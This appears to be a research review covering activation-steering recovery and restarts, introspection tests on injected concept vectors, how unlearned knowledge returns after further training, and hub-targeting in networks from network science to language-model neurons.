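### Features and prompts that change the restart rate

McKenzie and colleagues looked for parts of the model involved in restarting by shuffling unsteered answers among the questions. They found 26 SAE features that responded differently to matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce the restart rate.

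On 20 new questions, zeroing the features cut the number of answers that restarted and improved from 12 (5.0%) to 9 (3.8%). These counts are too small to establish much. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on on-topic text, so the group doesn't look like a simple detector of drift. In the main experiment, three-quarters of restarts remained after the ablation. Other features may have compensated, or the search may have missed the most important ones.

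Prompting had a much larger effect. With an added instruction to stop and get back on track after any drift, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%. The share of answers that restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts led to improvement in both cases, so the instruction made restarts more frequent but not more successful.

Fine-tuning had much the same effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers in which an assistant goes off-topic, admits it and starts again, and they computed the training loss only on the correction. The model restarted more often as the share of these examples in the training data grew, but its success rate stayed flat. The researchers did not steer the model during this training, and doing so might have taught it to recover more effectively.

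### Whether models detect the push itself

Researchers have also asked models directly whether they notice an intervention. In a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025, the researcher tells a model that some trials contain an injected "thought", adds a concept vector to its activations in those trials, and asks whether it detects one. Claude models sometimes detected the injected thought.

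Steering can also make a model answer "yes" when it has detected nothing. When Hahami and colleagues gave the test to Llama-3.1-8B, one setting appeared to reach 97.3% accuracy. They then asked unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The same injection raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 logits on these questions, compared with 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. The two shifts were almost identical at every layer and strength. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in the same model.

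A general bias towards "yes" can't explain a model's success on questions that ask where the injection is. Llama-3.1-8B could locate an injected sentence. It could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy (chance is 50%), but only when the injection came at an early layer. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models located an injection among ten positions more often than chance. They did poorly when the concept's name appeared in the text without any injection, so they weren't just detecting an unusual word.

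*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can detect injections. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength and never reported one that wasn't there. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports rose to 7.3%. They suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states.

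Researchers traced the model's detection of an injection to features just after it that respond to many kinds of disturbance. These features suppress later ones that would otherwise promote the answer "no". A bias along one direction can't fully account for the detection, because two exactly opposite pushes sometimes both led the model to report an injection. Without post-training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

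Models may detect only that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When it could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, it did little better than guessing. Models can also report an injection without being able to name the concept, according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

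A vague signal that something is wrong could lead a model to check its answer. But in these experiments the researchers asked the model about an injection, so the results don't show that a model uses such a signal when it is answering an ordinary question. A better test would give steered and unsteered models the same texts to continue, some on-topic and some off-topic. If steering itself can trigger a restart, the steered model should sometimes restart after on-topic text. Until someone runs that test, the better-supported explanation is that models restart because they read that the text has gone off-topic.

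### Returning without a restart

A model can also return to its usual answer without reporting that anything was wrong. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, then inserted text, as if the model had written it, arguing for the option it didn't normally choose. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. Across models, how well a model identified inserted text was almost unrelated to how often it resisted it. Counting only explicit restarts may therefore substantially underestimate how often models recover, although this study inserted text rather than steering activations.

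Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, recover from altered text even more reliably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the correct working of nine such models at points between 10% and 90% of the way through. They inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong step or an invented fact, then let the model continue. In most conditions, the models still reached the right answer nearly every time. Larger models did better, and early interruptions did more harm.

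Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" seem to help a model recover. Several kinds of disruption made these phrases more common. Paraphrasing the model's working without changing its content made them rarer, and accuracy fell. Paraphrasing also changes the style in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing phrases caused the fall. Recovering from random characters or misleading insertions could make the working more than 200% longer.

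Steering can target these checks directly. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction that makes a model continue its solution when it is about to express doubt, and added this direction at paragraph breaks in Qwen3-1.7B's written reasoning. On school-level mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% less and its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points across the model sizes tested. This steering removes some of the checks that a model could use to recover from a mistake or from other steering.

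Vitenko measured doubt by looking for English phrases such as "wait" in the first sentence of each paragraph. At full strength on hard problems, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts, and in one example it kept checking its work without using any of the listed phrases. The measure may therefore have missed some of the model's continued checking.

### When the text reinforces the steering

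The model's own text can also keep an effect going after steering stops. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), Zhu and Zhu steered only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to the models' other abilities. In one example, steering a single token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and it then refused the request without further steering. Brief steering could also change how a model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

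The intervention's effect can carry forward through the text and through the keys and values that the model stored while it was active. Zhu and Zhu could not tell which mattered more.

The effect of adding a vector to a model's activations doesn't quickly become self-sustaining within a single pass. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes experiments that added a vector and subtracted it at a later layer. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. A word the model writes, by contrast, enters the next pass at the first layer, so the whole network can process it.

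Models can also treat their own mistakes as a pattern to continue. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and rewrote the earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer did not.

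Whether the text weakens or reinforces steering probably depends on how clearly the steered text conflicts with the request. A list of body positions is plainly the wrong answer to a question about probability, and the model can still read the question as it writes. A polite tone or a refusal may not conflict with anything in the prompt, so the model is probably less likely to abandon it. This would explain why steering one token can be enough for some behaviours, while Llama-3.3-70B sometimes resists steering applied to every token. No experiment has yet compared steering that clearly conflicts with the request and steering that doesn't under the same conditions.

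Over a long conversation, steering can also fail without the model returning to its normal behaviour. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B over 20 turns and counted replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept. With a standard added vector, the share fell from 36% to 10% because the model became stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, it fell only from 93% to 80%, while the share of replies about the concept rose from 95% to 98%. The replies stayed on topic but became less fluent, so a falling success rate alone is poor evidence that a model is counteracting the steering.

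## How further training brings back what was removed

Unlearning changes the model's weights, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each answer. Further training also changes the weights, and it often brings the knowledge back. If the model recovers a fact that the new data couldn't have taught it, unlearning had only hidden that fact.

A fact that doesn't return after further training isn't necessarily gone, since the training may have been too short or too different to bring it out. To tell whether a returning fact was recovered or newly learned, researchers need a comparison model that never saw the forgotten data.

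### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues made this comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They compared a model that had learned about only some of the authors with versions of Llama-3.2-1B that had learned about all of them and then unlearned the rest. The table shows how much of the answers about the unlearned authors each model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1.

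| Model | Before further training | After training on retained authors | After training on retained and forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forgotten answers, NPO trains it to avoid them, and RMU scrambles the activations that the forgotten text produces. Further training on the retained authors did not change the comparison model's score, but it raised the score of every unlearned model. When the training also included the forgotten answers, the comparison model still scored only 0.071, so the RMU model's score of 0.742 came almost entirely from knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

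The result of such a comparison can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) applied it to image generators that had unlearned one class of images. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less of the class than a model retrained without that class, but on photographs of faces, every unlearned model regained more.

A good score before further training is a poor guide to what will return. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), across three models, the methods that looked best before further training let the most knowledge return afterwards. Gradient ascent had left Zephyr-7B unable to answer much of anything, so its apparent recovery was a partial repair of the model's general ability rather than a return of the forgotten knowledge.

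### Neurons that hide stored knowledge

Suppose stored knowledge adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. Unlearning could reduce the 3 to 0, or it could leave the 3 in place and train other neurons to subtract 4. The model avoids the right answer either way. But in the second case, if later training halves the subtraction, the net effect on the logit rises from -1 to +1.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that common unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than erase it. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability, which estimates whether the neuron supports or opposes that answer. For most methods, opposition grew more than support fell. They call the neurons behind this added opposition "spurious unlearning neurons". These neurons act like the counterweights described earlier, except that unlearning creates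 them. They appear mainly in the parts of attention that compute queries and keys, where they can cut the connection between a question and the stored answer.

Measurements of whole layers are consistent with this. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning. The activations were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that, so most of the processing that leads to the answer had evidently survived.

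Yang and colleagues also measured how often the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-3B gave the right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one. After unlearning by gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 did so only about 20% of the time. A network with no knowledge of the answer would do so 50% of the time. The much lower rate means these layers still carry information about which answer is right, because the model could not consistently rank that answer lower without it.

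To test whether the opposing neurons cause the relearning, Yang and colleagues modified gradient difference with a penalty that stops opposition from growing. They then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on others. Llama-3.2-3B reached 48% accuracy without the penalty and 15% with it.

The accuracies are hard to interpret, though, because each question had three options and the researchers kept only questions that the unlearned model got wrong. Accuracy therefore started at 0%, and a model that simply began guessing would rise to 33%. The 48% is evidence of recovery, but guessing could explain the 13% to 33% that the Llama models reached after training on ordinary instructions. On TOFU, which has no answer options, ordinary instructions brought back very little. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten answers brought back more, and the penalty reduced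 this recovery, though a good deal still returned. Word overlap with the rest of the forgotten answers rose from 19% to 45% without the penalty, and from 18% to 32% with it.

### Weights that move back the way they came

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a large model still stores a piece of knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks small enough to read. Each network takes a list of true-or-false inputs and learns to answer "yes" when at least one clause holds. A clause might require that inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 all be true. Each clause leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's weights, so researchers can check directly whether the clause is still stored.

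The researchers erased one clause until the networks no longer recognised it, while preserving the others. Gradient ascent left the clause's pattern almost untouched, and so did a second method, which calculates the weight change that would strengthen the clause and applies the opposite. The researchers then trained the networks only on the other clauses, which shared no inputs with the erased one. They counted the clause as recovered once a network recognised it 80% of the time.

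After the second method, the clause came back in 83% of runs, after a median of 14 passes through the data. After gradient ascent, it came back in 46% of runs within the 60-pass limit, after a median of 37 passes. It never came back this way in new networks that had learned only the other clauses by imitating the original network.

Random movement of the weights could in principle undo a shallow erasure. To check whether this had happened, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction the weights moved during the later training with the direction of the change that had erased the clause. On average, at least 96% of the movement's length lay along the line of the erasing change. For a clause with four inputs, a random movement would average about 42%. The measure ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along that line, but the return of the clause indicates that they mostly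 moved backwards.

Training on other data can reverse an edit only if it reaches the edited weights. For a weight that connects input j to output i, the update is

change in weight ∝ (activation of input j) × (error signal at output i)

If input j is inactive on all the new data, the weight doesn't change and the edit remains. Chen and colleagues used this to design a pruning method that sets weights to zero when their inputs are much more active on forgotten text than on retained text. With the strictest version, training on the retained authors raised the score for forgotten answers only from 0.055 to 0.079. When the training also included the forgotten authors, whose text activates those inputs again, the score still reached only 0.104. However, the pruned model scored only 0.38 on everything else, compared with 0.60 for the model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

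Where an edit is made also predicts relearning better than how large it is. Across models that still worked after unlearning, the distance the weights had moved had a rank correlation of −0.36 with later recovery. The correlation was −0.78 for a score of how closely the edit matched the weights used mainly for the forgotten text.

### Data with the same sentence form

If recovery happens through shared weights, further training should restore the most when the network represents the new data much like the forgotten data. *BLUR* (2025) tested this using similarity of topic. Training on text closely related to the forgotten subject restored more of the forgotten material than training on loosely related text, and even meaningless Latin filler restored a little.

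Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the sets of text in that comparison differed in size, so the models were trained for different numbers of steps. Recovery also often peaked partway through training. When the researchers used the same number of steps for every set and recorded the highest recovery, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately. After a model that had learned TOFU unlearned ten authors, they tested whether further training would let it give those authors' full names again. One group of models trained on other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another group trained on questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same wording as the test. The name questions brought back more of the forgotten names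 with all three unlearning methods. For example, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored forgotten names within a few updates, while the other questions about the same authors restored none.

This is surprising because only the first set contains the forgotten names. Yoon and colleagues explain that unlearning suppresses the words of the template, such as "The author's full name is", more than the name itself. Training on other authors' names restores the template, which brings back the stored name. Their remedy, rewording the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, made the names much less likely to return, which supports this explanation.

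The effect may be smaller for real knowledge. TOFU's name questions follow a rigid pattern, but most facts appear in many different sentences in pretraining data, so unlearning has no single template to suppress.

### Erasing one fact after another

Developers may receive requests to delete information over months or years, so they need to know whether later deletions disturb earlier ones. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (Schessl, July 2026) tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters. Schessl deleted each fact without training, using a formula to calculate the edit directly from the model's activations on sentences about that fact.

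Schessl first erased the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then a fact about the Colosseum and Rome, then one about insulin and the pancreas. After each edit, he measured the model's loss on the Eiffel Tower answer, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss was 0.05 nats before any edits, or a probability of about 95%. It rose to 8.91 when he erased the Eiffel Tower fact, then fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum edit and 4.85 after the insulin edit.

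A fall from 8.91 to 4.85 nats makes the answer about 58 times as likely, but the answer had become so unlikely that its probability rose only from about 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 130. The model was still far from reliably producing it. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss rose after the second edit and then fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the third. TinyLlama gave the answer a low probability from the start, and its loss hardly changed.

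The experiment covers six facts, with one test question each and no repeated runs. The edits also damaged Qwen2-0.5B broadly. In a variant that calculated all the edits in advance, erasing the Colosseum fact raised the loss on the unrelated insulin fact by 13 nats. Part of the apparent return may therefore be a general shift in the model's word probabilities. Changing the order of the edits gives firmer evidence that they interact. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the Colosseum fact was 0.85 or 6.50 nats, depending only on whether Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower or the Louvre first.

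Methods that unlearn by training give mixed results. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) made three deletions in a row and found that one older method tended to relearn the earlier material, while the paper's own method kept it forgotten. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) removed four topics in turn, including the Challenger disaster and Britney Spears's conservatorship. With its best method, only the last topic was still partly known, at 12%, and performance on retained knowledge fell by 1% to 3%. Earlier deletions can evidently survive later ones, but a developer would have to retest them after each edit to be sure.

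### Why pretrained knowledge is harder to remove

Most results on TOFU involve knowledge that researchers added by fine-tuning, which is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds in models that take both images and text as input. The models had learned real faces and landmarks in pretraining and invented ones in fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning settings, performance on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

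Part of the reason is simple. If fine-tuning added the knowledge, going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning removes it without harming anything the model knew then. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version, because the model learned it together with everything else. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing it has a minimum cost:

loss of other knowledge ≥ μd²/2 − ε₀d, where d = γ/K

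γ is how far the score on the target must fall, K limits how much that score can change per unit of movement in the weights, and d is the shortest distance the weights must move to produce that fall. The constants μ and ε₀ describe how other knowledge responds when the weights move. If the weights are near the best point for that knowledge, moving them by d must make it worse, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the distance. The assumptions rule out a direction that affects only the target. Real models may have some directions that come close to affecting only the target, and Chen and colleagues tried to find them by pruning.

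Knowledge learned by fine-tuning also seems less likely to return. Deeb and Roger ran their retraining test on random birthdays that a model had learned by fine-tuning. With two of their three methods, the model recovered much less of this knowledge than it did of facts from pretraining. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overstate how robust unlearning is, a warning that applies to most of the work on TOFU.

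### Which items resist unlearning

Some facts survive an unlearning run that removes others from the same set. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for the cause in each item's circuit, the set of connections inside the model that contribute most to its answer. They took one reference circuit from items that unlearning removed easily and another from items that survived it. They then scored every other item by

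difficulty = (1 − sₑ) / [(1 − sₑ) + (1 − sₕ)]

where sₑ and sₕ are the circuit's similarity to the easy and the hard reference. An item with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 has a difficulty of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which makes it fairly easy.

The score predicted how well unlearning would work. On TOFU's standard forget set, the average effectiveness was 57.8 on a scale where 100 means none of the original wording remains. It was 14.1 points lower on a set of hard items and 3.3 points higher on a set of easy ones. Unlearning the hard items also did more damage to other knowledge. The pathways for easy items were shorter and lay in the early and middle layers, while those for hard items were longer and ran closer to the output.

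This is a little surprising, because unlearning changes the later layers most, so items that depend on those layers might seem the easiest to remove. Longer pathways may leave more places where part of the computation can survive. Cheng and colleagues measured how well items resisted removal, not whether they came back after further training. The results from *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* suggest that an item could be easy to suppress and just as easy to restore.

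### Feedback and drift

Removed knowledge can return during further training through a feedback loop or through incidental drift. In a feedback loop, the removal raises the loss on the later training data, and training restores the knowledge because doing so lowers the loss again. In incidental drift, the weights change for some other reason and the knowledge happens to reappear.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes a simple case of feedback. The researchers took models trained to find names of people and places in text, deleted the neurons most important for a concept, and retrained the models on the same task. Performance recovered within a few passes through the data, as other neurons came to represent the concept in addition to their existing ones. Because the task required the concept, retraining would have rebuilt it even if no trace had remained, so its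 return doesn't show that the knowledge was still hidden in the model.

Feedback can also restore something that the new data doesn't need. The clearest example comes from knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. They store one vector for each entity and each relation, and use three vectors to score a fact such as "Paris, capital of, France". To delete a fact, an unlearning method moves the vectors of its two entities. This also worsens the scores of true facts about the same entities. Further training on true facts repairs those scores by moving the vectors back, which also restores the deleted fact.

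*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) measures how much deleted facts return, using a ranking score that is 1 when the model always ranks them first. Right after an existing method deleted the facts, the model scored 0.229, close to the 0.224 of a model retrained without them. Continued training on the same true facts raised the first model's score by 0.088 and the retrained model's by 0.038. The retrained model can regain some deleted facts because facts in a graph help to predict one another, so only the difference between the two increases, about 0.05, counts as a failure to forget.

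Two further tests support Fazel and colleagues' explanation. In the first, they took the model from before the continued training and replaced only the vectors of the entities in the deleted facts with the updated ones. This reproduced 95% to 105% of the rise. In the second, they removed the part of their own unlearning method that penalises disturbing the scores of neighbouring true facts. The excess recovery was then almost 50% larger, as expected if repairing those neighbours brings the deleted facts back.

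The TOFU name questions probably work similarly. Unlearning suppresses a template needed for answers about other authors, training restores the template, and the forgotten names return as a side effect. The readable networks also seem to fit this explanation, because their weights moved back along a specific line instead of drifting. But Kodama and colleagues leave open when and why training on other clauses has this effect. Schessl's edits had no training loss that could respond to the missing fact, so his result is not feedback in this sense.

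Fine-tuning also pushes directly against whatever the model currently tends to write. At each position, the update to the logits is proportional to the probabilities in the training data minus the model's own, so it lowers any token that the model favours more than the data does. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call the part that comes from the model's own probabilities the rebound force. In the simplest version of their theory, it is

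rebound = −p × (sum of squares within the trained behaviour) + (1 − p) × (sum of squares within the alternatives)

where p is the probability of the trained behaviour, and the sums use each token's share of its group. Suppose unlearning makes the model decline to answer 90% of the time. If it always declines with the same token, the first term is −0.9 × 1 = −0.9. If it spreads that probability evenly over ten tokens, the term is only −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. The theory therefore predicts that a narrow replacement behaviour will wear off faster than a varied one. Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this in safety training. They apply the theory to relearning only for knowledge that came from fine-tuning.

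A developer could check for feedback by measuring the loss on the planned training data just before and after unlearning. If the loss doesn't rise, later training has no damage to repair, and any return of the knowledge must have another cause. If it does rise, the developer can try to reduce the damage before training continues, as Fazel and colleagues did with their penalty. Filtering the knowledge out of the pretraining data leaves the model no earlier state to return to, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) confirms that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does.

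## Targeting the most connected nodes

A researcher could target the parts of a network that it depends on most, instead of tracing what compensates for an intervention. A simple rule for finding these parts comes from network science, which studies systems as different as the internet and friendships. The rule is to choose the hubs, the nodes with far more connections than most others.

The classic argument comes from *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had about four links. In the other, each new node tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs and left most nodes with few links.

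They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between any two that remained. In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of nodes didn't change this distance, because a randomly chosen node almost always has few connections. Removing the most connected 5% doubled it, and removing about 18% in the same way broke the network into small pieces. The network without hubs broke up at 28%, and the order of removal hardly mattered. The internet of the time was even more fragile than the network with hubs. On a map of 6,209 nodes, removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled the average distance.

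This argument is about whether nodes can still reach each other. In a transformer, deleting one component doesn't cut off the others, because the residual stream runs straight to the output. So targeting hubs in a language model needs a different justification, for example that many later computations depend on what the hub writes.

### Three ways to count connections

Researchers measure how central a node is in several ways. Degree is the number of connections a node has. Strength is the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. Betweenness is the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through the node. The table gives all three for a small network, counting every connection as one step.

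| Node | Connections (weight) | Degree | Strength | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (0.8), C (0.3) | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| B | A (0.8), C (0.2) | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | A (0.3), B (0.2), D (0.1) | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| D | C (0.1), E (0.6) | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| E | D (0.6) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

C has the most connections, and removing it separates A and B from D and E. But its connections are weak, so it ties for the lowest strength. Removing A takes away 1.1 of the network's total weight of 2.0 and leaves the other four nodes connected. The best target therefore depends on what kind of damage the researcher wants. If connections have a direction, out-degree counts the nodes that a node affects, and in-degree counts the nodes that affect it.

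Removing a hub also removes more connections than removing an average node, so comparing hubs with random nodes isn't quite fair. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) controlled for this in a simulated network of brain cells. Removing the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the highest degree made the response to a stimulus slower and less synchronised. Removing the same number of neurons or connections at random did less harm. However, removing random connections was also among the most harmful changes for the signal-to-noise ratio, so part of a hub's importance may just be its number of connections.

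### Central symptoms

In the network theory of mental disorders, symptoms cause one another. Poor sleep leads to fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and eventually the symptoms can keep each other going without the original trigger. If that is right, treating the most connected symptom might relieve the others.

In *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks*, Castro, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) simulated removing symptoms one at a time from 51 published networks of 5 to 120 symptoms each. They chose the order either at random or by degree, strength, or one of two measures of how much a symptom links different groups.

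| Effect of removing symptoms | Highest degree first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in the number of separate pieces | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Largest increase in average path length (steps) | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Symptoms removed before half the connections are gone | 24% | 19% |

Hub attacks did better only at breaking the networks into pieces. The path-length result may be a side effect of that, because only symptoms in the same piece have a path between them, and paths within a small piece are short. The 50% in the last row is hard to explain. A connection survives only if both symptoms it joins remain, so removing a random 19% of symptoms should leave about 0.81 × 0.81 = 66% of the connections on average. I therefore don't take these simulations as evidence that random targeting is better, but they provide only modest support for targeting hubs.

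The larger objection is that the connections in these networks are statistical. Researchers estimate them from questionnaires that many people each answer once. If an untreated illness causes both fatigue and low mood, the two will be correlated, but relieving one won't change the other. Castro and colleagues cite earlier work in which the usual centrality measures were only weakly related to a symptom's causal influence. They also describe a treatment study of social anxiety in which how common a symptom was had a consistent link to later improvement across questionnaires, but the symptom's centrality did not.

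*Intervening on psychopathology networks* (2022) introduced NodeIdentifyR, a program that simulates treating a symptom instead of deleting it. It uses the Ising model, in which each symptom is either on or off:

log-odds that symptom i is on = τᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

Here τᵢ is the symptom's own tendency to be on, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to symptom j, and xⱼ is 1 if symptom j is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose τ is −1 and two active neighbours have weights of 0.5 and 0.8. The log-odds that the symptom is on are then 0.3, which is a probability of 57%. If treatment lowers τ to −3, the probability falls to 15%, which makes the neighbours less likely to be on too. The program changes one symptom's τ at a time, simulates many people and compares the average number of active symptoms.

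*Simulating Interventions for Symptoms Linking Problematic Social Networking Sites Use* reports that the program picked intrusive thinking as the best treatment target for survivors of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. *A simulation-based network analysis of intervention targets for comorbid symptoms* covers depression and anxiety in Chinese healthcare workers. In its simulations, relieving loss of pleasure lowered the average from 6.17 to 4.10, while worsening guilt raised it the most, to 8.89. Treatment and prevention may therefore have different best targets.

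The best targets in simulations are sometimes the most central symptoms. *Potential symptom management targets following transarterial chemoembolization in patients with hepatocellular carcinoma* studied people treated for liver cancer. Nausea, bloating and dry mouth had the highest strength and were also the three best targets in simulation. Targeting dry mouth had the largest effect, with 1.22 fewer symptoms per person.

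The treated symptom itself can contribute at most 1 to each reduction, so at least 0.22 of the 1.22 must have come from other symptoms. In *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system*, relieving the best targets lowered the average only from 24.2 to about 23.6, and the treated symptom alone could explain that drop.

These simulations assume that the estimated connections are causal, so they can't answer the objection about causes. They also don't follow real patients, whose symptoms may return after treatment.

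### Well-connected people in Honduran villages

Targeting a hub can also mean starting a change there, which is closer to steering than to ablation. A trial published in 2015 tested this with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages by promoting multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. The researchers started with the 5% of people whom others most often named as friends or family in some villages, and with randomly chosen people in others. They measured adoption by counting how many villagers redeemed tickets for the products.

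Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, reanalysed the trial and argue that whether hubs are the wrong people to start with depends on the adoption threshold, the share of a person's contacts who must adopt something before that person does. Someone with seven contacts needs one of them to adopt if the threshold is 10%, but two if it is 15%, and a hub is only one contact. If the hub's contacts have few ties to each other, many people hear about the product but few hear about it more than once.

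In one set of simulations, 100 people had seven ties each on average, the ten best-connected people adopted first, and the threshold was 15%. Everyone eventually adopted when ties were random, but only slightly more than half did when ties were concentrated on a few people. A regression fitted to further simulations implies that concentrating the ties increases the advantage of starting with hubs over starting with random people when the threshold is below about 12%, and reduces it when the threshold is higher. Nothing spread at thresholds of 30% or higher.

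The evidence from the villages is much weaker, with each result based on nine villages. Hsiao and Christakis report that, where the trial started with hubs, chlorine adoption was lower in villages with more concentrated ties. For multivitamins, they found a flat or slightly positive relationship. They assume multivitamins have a lower threshold because more people adopted them.

There also seems to be a problem with how they measured concentration. They fitted each village's ties to the formula

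P(k) ∝ k^(−α)

where P(k) is the share of people with k ties, and they interpret a larger α as more concentration. But a larger α makes very well-connected people rarer. People with 100 ties are 100 times rarer than people with 10 ties if α is 2, and 1,000 times rarer if α is 3. Unless the researchers reversed the scale in a step they don't describe, the chlorine result points in the opposite direction from their conclusion. The simulations don't have this problem, because they set concentration directly through how strongly ties favour people who already have many.

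### Hub neurons in language models

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in a layer's hidden state (5,120 per layer in the largest model they tested), not the MLP neurons discussed so far. They recorded each neuron's value as the model read a text, then weighted the connection between every pair by how strongly the two neurons' values correlated across tokens. A hub is a neuron with high total correlation with the rest of its layer, so this measure is closer to strength than to degree.

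They then disabled 1% of the middle-layer neurons in five Qwen2.5 models, setting them to zero on every token, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Disabling random neurons cut accuracy by less than 1%, and disabling those with the highest activations cut it by at least 20%. Disabling the hubs cut it by 45.4% in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and by 69.8% in the largest (14 billion).

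These figures look like relative drops to about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The largest model normally scores about 80%, and losing 69.8% of that leaves 24%. The smallest scores about 47%, and losing 45.4% of that leaves 26%. Larger models therefore lose more mainly because they start with higher scores, and the result doesn't mean they depend more on their hubs.

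A model that scores at chance on every subject has suffered general damage. This is unsurprising, because nearly 40 of the 50 neurons with the highest average connectivity were hubs on every text that Zheng and colleagues checked. A neuron that is central regardless of what the text is about is unlikely to control one particular behaviour.

The correlations also don't show how the model's components are connected. Two numbers in the same hidden state don't feed into each other, and they may be correlated because an earlier component writes to both. The ablation is causal evidence that these neurons matter, but it doesn't establish that they matter because of their connections.

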